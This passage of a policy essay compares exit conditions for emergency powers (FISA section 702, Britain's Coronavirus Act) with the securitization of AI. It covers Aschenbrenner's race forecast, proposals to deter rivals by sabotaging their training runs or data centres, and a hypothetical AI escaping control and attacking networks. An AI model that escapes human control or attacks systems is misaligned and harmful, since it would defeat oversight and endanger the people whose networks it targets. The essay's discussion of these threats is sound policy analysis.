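Supporters had presented renewal as a matter of survival. Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing the authority would "significantly impair U.S. security". This failed to persuade enough members, and in that sense section 702 had returned to normal politics, where members trade one thing for another. They could decide whether to renew the power by bargaining over a digital currency, without deciding whether the power was justified, which was not quite the debate that sunset clauses are meant to prompt.

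Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order in force on that day stays valid until it expires. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so the programme can run until 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target unless Congress restores the section. Two Senate committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a renewal soon, so that companies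 would not start refusing to comply.

The public still cannot read the most relevant evidence, the court's ruling on the March order. The court approved the order but objected to search tools that let analysts access Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but IBTimes UK reported that it had published neither by late October.

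Congress had still not settled the matter by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Members who wanted a warrant rule could then object only by voting against the whole defence budget. Timing also matters because the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new members may well be less friendly to the programme. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. The lapse has given reformers leverage that none of the earlier deadlines did, though that leverage may last only until the defence bill passes.

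### What studies of other countries have found

Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974. The Act was to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it for a quarter of a century before passing a permanent Terrorism Act in 2000.

Research on sunset clauses in security law consists mostly of case studies, and much of it is sceptical. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams examined Australia in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012) and doubted that the clauses had led to much effective scrutiny. Australia's control orders, which let courts restrict people who have not been convicted of anything, began in 2005 with a ten-year limit. Parliament extended them in 2014, before they expired, and has done so again since. Over ten years, many of the members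 who insisted on an expiry date may also have left parliament. John Ip compared several countries in *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) and reached a more mixed conclusion.

Canada is the best counterexample. After September 2001 its parliament allowed police to arrest people to prevent a terrorist act and judges to compel testimony from people who might know of one. Both powers would expire after five years unless extended. In February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them. The police had hardly used the powers, and the opposition could outvote the minority government. Parliament restored both powers in 2013, voting days after the Boston Marathon bombing.

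These cases can't show what would have happened without expiry dates. Legislators tend to put them on the powers they find most troubling (Liu describes the three American provisions as among the most controversial), so frequent renewal does not prove that the dates were useless. Permanent versions of the same powers might have attracted less scrutiny. The record suggests that a deadline guarantees little beyond a vote. Whether members deliberate before voting depends on what they know and who is pressing them.

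### The Coronavirus Act 2020

The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020. It was more than three hundred pages long, and the Commons passed it in one day, 23 March, without a recorded vote. It became law two days later. It included provisions for detaining people who might be infectious, registering retired nurses, paying wages, postponing elections and holding court hearings by video.

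Most of the provisions would expire after two years, although ministers could end individual provisions early or extend them by six months at a time. After MPs from several parties pressed for more control, the government also agreed to a Commons vote every six months. If MPs refused to continue the temporary provisions, ministers would have 21 days to end them.

MPs approved every motion to continue the powers. On 30 September 2020 they debated for ninety minutes, the usual limit for motions of this kind, and voted 330 to 24 in favour. On 25 March 2021 they voted 484 to 76 in favour, after an afternoon's debate that also covered the rules for leaving lockdown. On 19 October 2021 they approved the third motion without a vote.

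The form of the vote discouraged scrutiny because each motion covered all the temporary provisions. An MP who disliked the detention powers could vote against them only by also voting against emergency sick pay and extra nurses. Yet MPs had plenty to discuss, since the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed charges brought under the act's powers over potentially infectious people and found that every one was wrong.

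The votes also did not cover the main legal basis for England's lockdowns, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date. That Act lets ministers make urgent regulations first and seek Parliament's approval afterwards. The first lockdown began on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not debate the regulations behind it until 4 May. The government chose not to use a stricter law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under which emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after thirty days in any case. Even a carefully written exit condition does little to constrain ministers if they can get the same powers from another statute that lacks one.

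MPs gained more influence when they could vote on particular rules. On the day of the first six-monthly vote, the health secretary, facing a revolt in his own party, promised that MPs would vote on significant national measures before they took effect, wherever possible. On 14 December 2021 nearly a hundred Conservatives voted against requiring COVID passes at nightclubs and large events. The measure passed by 369 to 126 only because the opposition supported it. The revolt made further restrictions politically difficult, and the pass requirement ended in late January.

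The last legal duty to self-isolate in England ended on 24 February 2022, and most of what remained of the Coronavirus Act expired a month later. Both came more than a year before the World Health Organization ended its global emergency on 5 May 2023. Ministers had already given up some powers early, including those to detain infectious people and ban gatherings, and they never brought into force a provision that would have made it easier to detain mental health patients in England.

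A few measures survived. Ministers extended the rules on video links in courts by six months, and Parliament made a version of them permanent in the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022. Scotland's parliament gave its ministers standing public health powers to replace some of the temporary ones. The 1984 act remains in force, so a future health secretary could order another lockdown in much the same way.

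### Why the lockdowns ended and the surveillance continued

The lockdowns ended even though the statute behind them had no expiry date, while section 702 remained in force past several expiry dates. Each set of lockdown regulations had a short time limit, but ministers could replace a set overnight, and repeatedly did. The limits alone therefore could not have ended the restrictions.

Much of the difference comes from who bore the burden. Lockdown closed schools, pubs and churches, kept families from funerals, and required the Treasury to spend about £70 billion on the wages of millions of people. A family in a small flat had a worse time than one with a garden, but nearly every voter was affected and every MP heard about it. Section 702 targets foreigners abroad, who cannot vote in American elections. Americans whose messages the FBI searches seldom find out, so they have no particular reason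 to write to their representatives.

The visibility of a measure matters separately from the burden it imposes. A shopkeeper knows whether the shop is allowed to open and can tell a reporter about it. Before 2013, nobody could have complained about the bulk collection of phone records without first learning that it existed. Congress ended that form of collection within two years of Snowden revealing it, even though most people had noticed no effect on their lives. Burden and visibility together may also explain why the video hearings lasted. Courts and lawyers saw them every day, but the burden fell mostly on defendants and witnesses, a small group that changes constantly.

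Agencies' dependence on a power also influences what happens when it is due to expire. By the US government's own account, section 702 supplies material for over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (Michigan Public, 2026). An agency that has built its work around a power will have experts, examples and warnings ready whenever the deadline approaches. By contrast, very few British institutions needed lockdown to do their ordinary work. The police had to enforce confusing rules, and the Treasury wanted the spending to stop.

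People could also roughly judge the danger of COVID-19 for themselves. The British government published daily counts of infections, hospital admissions and deaths, and anyone could see the numbers fall as vaccination spread. Evidence about terrorism is mostly secret, and it is hard to interpret even for those who have it, because a year without an attack may mean the threat has faded or surveillance is working.

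A simpler explanation is that the pandemic became less dangerous. By early 2022 most British adults had been vaccinated and the dominant variant was milder, so lockdown would have done less good. This surely explains a large part of the outcome, and it limits what the case can show about emergencies in which the danger persists. But the other causes still matter, because a falling risk helps to end emergency measures only if people can see it fall and someone wants the measures gone. Congress renewed the counter-terrorism powers even after bin Laden's death, which was as visible a sign of progress as counter-terrorism is likely to offer.

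Securitization scholars seem to have written more about how governments declared the COVID-19 emergency than about how it ended. Michael Murphy was an early exception. In *COVID-19 and emergency eLearning* (2020), he treated the sudden move of university teaching online as an emergency measure and warned that universities might keep it afterwards without asking whether it was good teaching. He wanted them to desecuritize it deliberately. His concern fits the video hearings better than lockdown, because a measure that saves an institution money and bothers few people can continue even when everyone agrees that the emergency is over.

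### What the inquiries asked

In Britain the main inquiry began after the restrictions had ended. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, held its first public hearings in 2023. In its report on political decision-making, published in November 2025, the inquiry judged the response "too little, too late" and cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. It also recommended time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to Parliament on their use. These would strengthen exit conditions like the renewal votes, which MPs had passed three times with little scrutiny.

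These are mostly questions about competence and procedure. The inquiry also collected thousands of personal accounts of isolation, bereavement and lost schooling. Those accounts could be a starting point for arguing about questions of value, such as how many months of a child's education are worth giving up to protect an older person, and who should decide. An inquiry can record how ministers answered such questions, and criticize them for not asking them, but it cannot answer them for the country.

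The American inquiries had a similar emphasis. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board asked whether the phone-records programme was lawful and whether it worked. It also considered how mass collection affects a free society, for example by making journalists' sources afraid to call. That was closer to value deliberation, and it took place while the programme was still running, because a leak had made the facts public and a deadline was approaching. Britain's Parliament held its last scheduled debate on the COVID-19 emergency powers in October 2021. Once the Coronavirus Act had expired, MPs no longer had a set date when they had to discuss what the country had been willing to give up.

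## AI as a matter of national security

Governments took counter-terrorism and COVID-19 powers first and argued about ending them afterwards. With AI, writers outside government described an emergency and the measures it would require well before any government had adopted most of them. The best-known description is *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 160 pages that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024.

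### Aschenbrenner's race

Aschenbrenner extends past trends in computing power, spending and algorithms to conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive by about 2027. By AGI he means AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a reader's outline of his essay, AGI will then speed up AI research, vastly superhuman systems will follow about a year later, and whoever controls them will gain a decisive military advantage through faster progress in every field of science.

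Aschenbrenner (2024) presents AI development as a contest that the United States must win. His referent object is the country and the "free world" it leads, whose "very survival" he says will be at stake. The threat is that China will build superintelligence first, or steal it. He worries most that China will steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, just as AI becomes able to automate AI research.

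Aschenbrenner expects extraordinary measures. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the national security state will step in and that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, because "No startup can handle superintelligence." Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists two more measures: securing the laboratories as tightly as the B-21 bomber and using nuclear deterrence to protect American data centres. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats his cost comparison, in which the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today.

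He wrote for the officials who could start such a project and the researchers who would staff it. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, and urged policymakers to examine his assumptions closely. His financial interest is a good reason to check the forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

Aschenbrenner also takes the danger from AI itself seriously. He calls controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem, and he wants a lead over China partly to gain time to solve it. A country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months on safety at the most dangerous point, but a country one or two months ahead could not. He fears dictators with superintelligence because he does not know what the right values are, and he hopes America will keep letting very different values flourish. His plan therefore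 resembles Ord's sequence with victory over China added at the start, and it too depends on the emergency coming to an end.

### A strategy of mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which had just won a large military AI contract. They reject an American Manhattan Project for AI on the grounds that China would notice it and would act to avoid being dominated.

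Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a country came to suspect from satellite images and spies that a rival was close to a superintelligent system, it could first try to corrupt the training run with a cyberattack. If that failed, it could threaten the power supply or bomb the data centre. If every great power knows that the others can do this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. They also propose controls on chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and more domestic manufacturing of chips and drones.

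The referent object here is the survival of states and the balance of power between them. The threats are a rival's bid for dominance, terrorists armed with AI, and the loss of human control. The intended audience is the governments of the great powers, above all that of the United States. Everyone might benefit if the threat of sabotage kept states from building an uncontrollable system. But each state would have to keep spying on its rivals' data centres for as long as any of them could build such a system, so this arrangement would also keep AI in the hands of the security agencies.

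### Whether talk of a race creates the race

The most detailed criticism of Aschenbrenner came from Gideon Futerman, who posted *Against Aschenbrenner* in July 2024. He drew on Sears's finding that attempts to protect humanity usually fail when national security becomes the dominant story. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and 6 of "humanity". Only one of its 7 uses of "existential" clearly referred to the risk that AI poses to humanity, and 3 referred to an "existential race" with China.

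Word counts are a crude measure, and Aschenbrenner could answer that protecting the free world is his way of protecting everybody. Futerman anticipated this answer and accepted that Aschenbrenner was not simply a nationalist, but thought the policies would turn out the same whatever the motive, as they often did in the Cold War.

His more important claim is that the essay helps create the race it describes. AGI will be enormously expensive on Aschenbrenner's own figures. Governments will pay for it only if they believe their survival depends on it, so a persuasive essay about survival makes them more likely to fund it and brings AGI closer. Officials may also believe they are in a race when they are not. The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and in the late 1950s American politicians campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet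 Union's favour that did not exist.

Futerman also saw a problem with the plan to spend the lead on safety. To get a large lead, the country must treat AI as a matter of national survival. To use the lead, it must stop treating AI that way and let people slow the work down, but by then the agencies, their budgets and their habit of worrying that China will catch up will be in place. This seems the best argument in the exchange, because it doesn't depend on China's intentions or on whether the race was real.

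Stephen Clare replied under the post that Futerman had treated the choice as one between stories and had neglected incentives. He quoted a passage in which Aschenbrenner calls an international safety treaty "fanciful". If both governments understood AI well enough to fear it, they would also understand that falling a few months behind might leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to be tempted too. Charlie Harrison made the related point that military and economic incentives might do at least as much as rhetoric to turn AI into a security matter.

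Futerman admitted that he had overlooked the passage. He replied that states that mainly fear being attacked might find a stable agreement attractive, and that predicting distrust tends to produce it. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner, who gives cooperation about 140 words, was far too dismissive of it. But he wanted a comparison of the risks on both sides, since cooperation might also bring dangers, such as the spread of the technology or a stable authoritarian order.

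The history of atomic energy supports Clare to some extent, because Stalin wanted the bomb regardless of how Americans talked about it. But by 1946 everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do. Nobody has seen superintelligence give a country a decisive advantage, so a government's incentive to race depends on forecasts from people like Aschenbrenner. Rhetoric therefore probably matters more for AI than it did for the bomb, at least until people have seen what AI can do for an army.

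Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells doubt that national security and the safety of humanity always conflict. A government that keeps model weights from China also keeps them from terrorists, and one that stops AI from helping with biological weapons protects its neighbours too. In their view, the choice of referent object matters less than what a government fears and how it responds. Fear of engineered germs can lead states to cooperate even if each thinks only of itself, while fear of losing to a rival pushes them to rush and possibly to attack the rival's data centres. This argument weakens Futerman's general claim, but his objection to Aschenbrenner still holds, because the main fear in *Situational Awareness* is of losing to a rival.

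### Leicht's warning

A week after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Anton Leicht objected in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* to the assumption, made in both that paper and Aschenbrenner's essay, that security agencies would inevitably take a leading role in AI. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does, to mean any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to the national security establishment, whether or not anyone has declared an emergency.

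Leicht calls this process irreversible and gives three reasons. Information becomes privileged, so outside experts can no longer check what officials tell them. Companies with defence contracts gain an advantage that newcomers can't easily overcome. The Pentagon acquires another budget item, which it will resist giving up. He also expects democratic oversight to suffer, because a government can declare the balance of risks and benefits a security matter and stop explaining its decisions.

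Leicht offered evidence that none of this had to happen. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the American defence budget, and he saw no sign that the Pentagon was recruiting leading researchers or buying chips on a massive scale. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build data centres for OpenAI, in January 2025, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. The New Atlantis described the same announcement as a step towards Aschenbrenner's Manhattan Project. Leicht's reading is better supported, since the money was private and the president passed up an obvious chance to call the plan a military triumph. The Chinese Communist Party was treating AI companies much like car makers, with far less control than it has over weapons manufacturers.

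There were also commercial reasons. AI companies earned money from ordinary customers and could raise enormous sums from investors, so unlike the builders of the atomic bomb, they did not need the state. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that governments have been content to remain customers for electricity, steel, explosives and computers, even though armies need all four.

Leicht suspected that so many people talked as if the security state were about to take over because several groups stood to gain. Established AI companies could use government ties to keep out competitors, and defence firms wanted contracts. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who disliked regulating business would accept safety rules for a strategic weapon. Others then adjusted their proposals to fit the expected trend, which strengthened it. Leicht conceded that an outside shock could still overwhelm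 the obstacles to such a takeover.

### The language of official documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined how American institutions had been describing AI. They labeled passages in twenty-five texts with thirty codes, such as "threat" or "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory, added others after an initial reading, and used software to count how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

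"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 passages, followed by "risk" with 1,135, "militarization" with 575, "regulation" with 457, "threat" with 383 and "adversary" with 255. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times, while "regulation" did so once. American officials thus seem to have used one vocabulary for managing a hazard and another for opposing an enemy.

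Individual documents show the same division. In President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, "regulation" made up about 20% of the codings and "militarization" under 2%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, the figures were about 3% and 11%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in that report. They think each institution's mandate explains most of the difference. The party in power may matter too, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term, but they had too few documents to tell.

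The totals are less informative than they appear. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched for government documents that discussed AI together with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so they were bound to find a lot of security language. Long documents also add more to the counts than short ones. The contrasts between documents are much harder to attribute to how the documents were selected or how long they are.

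A second study compares three jurisdictions. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, took official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025, and mapped which terms appeared within fifteen words of each other. They scored each pair by normalized pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two terms occur together with how often they would by chance:

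NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of fifteen-word windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 for unrelated terms and 1 for terms that only occur together.

| Jurisdiction | Most connected term | Terms closest to "safety" | What AI is treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | high risk | health (0.517), security (0.319) | A product to certify |
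| United States | risk | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | A system to optimize |
| China | *anquan* (both "safety" and "security") | stability (0.242), evaluation or testing (0.226) | Infrastructure to keep stable |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for fundamentally different things, and call this structural incommensurability. Negotiators might agree on "AI safety," yet officials in Brussels would then regulate hazards like those of medical products, while officials in Beijing would regulate social order. On this view, coordination can fail even without hostility on any side.

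The American result is weaker than it looks in the table. A word used once falls inside fifteen overlapping windows, and Guo and Zhang report a count of fifteen for "robustness" in the American texts, so they seem to have found the word only once, right beside "safety". The European link with health is much stronger because it rests on about 65 uses. The American texts also include Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so part of the American material was out of date before the period ended.

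The study does show fairly well how ordinary most of these rules are. European officials want technical documentation, and Chinese ones want companies to register their services and label generated content. These procedures are closer to Corry's riskification than to emergency rule, even though leaders in all three places have talked about AI as a strategic contest.

### What governments have done

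American rhetoric about AI became more martial. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. That November Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, called the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission works with private companies and has not taken over any of their laboratories.

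The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets a US president control the distribution of scarce materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts that promote the national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that a president might use these powers to claim most of the available computing capacity. Private companies could then no longer train the most advanced models, and the government would have centralized AGI development without formally nationalizing any company.

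Its actual measures have been smaller, and it has withdrawn or softened several of them.

| American measure | Begun | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report the largest training runs, under the Defense Production Act | October 2023 | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Worldwide limits on exports of AI chips and the most advanced model weights | January 2025 | The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025 |
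| Block on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April 2025 | The government relented that summer in return for 15% of the revenue |
| Block on sales of the more powerful H200 to China | October 2023 | Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales for a 25% share |

The first entry was backed by an emergency law but required little. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe, drug and aircraft makers routinely report test results to the state without anyone calling it an emergency. The chip controls are more exceptional. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep a rival from buying the hardware for advanced AI, and it has pressed its allies to help.

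*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) describes such controls as attempts to move commercial AI into the realm of security from above. Their success depends on the audience. European firms that have used Chinese hardware for years without trouble may not accept that it threatens their survival. The chip sales suggest that even the American government was not wholly persuaded that the chips endangered the nation, since it let China have them in return for 25% of the revenue. Setting a price turns the control into a trade-off of the kind made in normal politics.

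The nearest thing to an extraordinary measure against an American AI company came in February 2026. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and his department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court. The dispute was about what a state may do with AI, and it took place in public largely because a private company could still refuse the government's demands.

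Secrecy has spread less in AI than it did in atomic energy. The armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI models on classified networks, and Biden's national security memorandum on AI of October 2024 had a classified annex, but no law makes AI research "born secret". AI companies keep their weights and many of their methods from the public, mostly to protect them from competitors, so outsiders can lack the facts even without an emergency.

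Much of what the government has done in the name of the race is refuse limits on AI. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. That September, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected international control of AI. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. When the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump again rejected limits, according to the Axios article *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*.

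In the Copenhagen School's examples, a government invokes survival to impose secrecy or suspend rights. With AI, survival was more often a reason to exempt an industry from rules that other industries follow. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that this takes away the public's choice of how much risk to accept. They contrast it with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped to develop civil nuclear power. Starr suggested an upper limit for reactors of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. But he held that in a democracy the engineer's role ends with measuring the risk, and that society decides whether to take it.

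Their history somewhat overstates how much the public could debate nuclear technology during the Cold War. Citizens did eventually argue about reactors, but hardly anyone outside the government could argue about the hydrogen bomb. The comparison with civil nuclear power still counts against the AI companies, because much of what they sell is for civilian use and they have largely set their own limits. If they are exempted from outside scrutiny because of an arms race, the public loses its say over office software as well as weapons.

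### The accord, the force and the channel

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

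On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The name sounds like that of an emergency body, and the choice of an intelligence chief moves AI towards the security agencies in Leicht's sense. But the appointment alone does not force anyone to do anything. The force will become an extraordinary measure only if it gets powers that an ordinary regulator would lack, or uses secrecy to avoid questions that such a regulator would have to answer.

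The third step was with China. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Guo and Zhang would expect this kind of difference, but it need not matter for a hotline. If an AI system escapes control and starts attacking Chinese networks, officials in Beijing mainly need to know quickly that nobody in Washington ordered the attack.

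This is Wæver's second option, in which rivals still see each other as threats but try to keep their precautions from alarming the other side. It is also modest evidence against Aschenbrenner's pessimism about agreements. But a channel for reporting accidents gives neither country much reason to cheat, so it doesn't show that a treaty limiting AI would hold.

### How Leicht's claims have fared

Leicht's claim that securitization was not inevitable looks right so far, a year and a half later. The leading American laboratories are still private companies that sell to the public, and Trump has resisted binding rules more often than he has asked for emergency ones. Aschenbrenner predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028, so he may yet be right. A serious attack or accident could also change the politics within days, as Leicht acknowledged.

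Leicht's claim about irreversibility needs more qualification. The US government dropped a reporting duty and a worldwide export rule within months of a change of president, and it has agreed to relax some of its chip controls in exchange for money. But those regulations had rich opponents and few beneficiaries. Leicht was writing about secrets, contractors and budgets, which are harder to undo and have been growing. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

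The dispute with Anthropic suggests that he was only partly right about contractors. A defence contract did not protect the company once it had displeased the defence secretary. But the department kept using AI. It reached an agreement with OpenAI for its classified networks within hours of breaking with Anthropic, and officers who relied on one company's model could expect to switch to another's.

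## AI as a threat to humanity, and the exit conditions in proposals to halt it

Aschenbrenner and the defence officials who buy AI think first of rivalry between states. Since 2023 another group, including many people who build AI, has warned that the technology endangers the whole species. If governments accepted that warning and acted on it, the result would be a macrosecuritization with humanity as its referent object, and the remedy would be joint restraint. Some of the group want to halt the most advanced work and have written down what would have to happen before it could resume, so people can examine these exit conditions before any emergency begins.

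### From a warning to a prohibition

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By the Copenhagen School's definition, the statement was only half of a securitizing move, because the signatories named an existential threat but requested no particular measure against it.

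Someone could sign the sentence and want AI handled either like pandemics or like nuclear weapons, which involve different kinds of politics. Governments prepare for pandemics mostly through vaccines, stockpiles and public health agencies, and Britain gave up most of its emergency powers over COVID-19 within two years. The nuclear powers have kept their weapons under emergency rules for eighty years.

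The organizers said they wanted more debate. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble, in which they explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the sentence was meant to "open up discussion". The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the same hope. In securitization theory, a claim about survival usually cuts discussion short. A head of government can silence critics with such a claim, but scientists whose fears many people find far-fetched have to win an argument first. Hendrycks told the press that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed. The comparison is awkward because Bohr and Franck made their wartime appeals in secret and failed to persuade their governments.

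Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the warning protected the companies. He says that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its wording in September 2023, praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing for a weaker AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In his view, company heads talk about the end of civilization to distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes. The sequence is suggestive, but he has no direct evidence of a plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked. The final AI Act placed extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, which legislators might not have done without some alarm about future systems. His explanation also does not fit Hinton, who had just left Google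 to speak freely about the danger.

Other campaigners did ask for specific measures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped. In October 2025 the institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and which has gathered 71,390 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right.

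A prohibition can be an ordinary political measure. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning through ordinary legislation after public debate, and a parliament could ban superintelligence in the same way. The ban would become extraordinary if governments imposed it without debate, or if enforcing it required them to inspect each other's data centres and punish states that never agreed to it. The statement's one sentence on the ban doesn't specify how it would be adopted or enforced.

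### Asking for brakes

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives also signed. The signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

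The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter want the capacity to take an extraordinary measure later. That made the letter easy to sign, as the blogger thezvi notes with approval in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. People could support it without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether the time to act had come. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that governments might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, promised to fight to make sure that "we don't pause forever", and feared a bureaucracy of endless gates that nobody could pass. The letter contains no exit condition, since no measure has begun. But the people who design the means of slowing AI development will also decide how a slowdown ends, and viemccoy's worry suggests that some signatories would want that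 settled early.

Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wrote that democratic processes should settle the pace of progress, but could not do so unless the public and policymakers had the necessary information. He wanted companies to start by disclosing more about their training runs and internal use of AI. With atomic energy and mass surveillance, emergency government began by restricting this kind of information, so Wolfe's order of steps is unusual and probably better.

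Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, thought the letter far too mild. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, officials would close it at once and would not begin the announcement by praising its potential to improve commutes. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a city can close a bridge on its own, whereas halting AI may require rivals to halt too.

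Legislators took up the language of pacing in September. The New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal from the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. The sponsors asked all the leading laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and to cooperate until safety progress had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race for capability. This is an exit condition of a sort, but nobody knows how to measure the two rates on the same scale, and the companies would judge whether the condition had been met.

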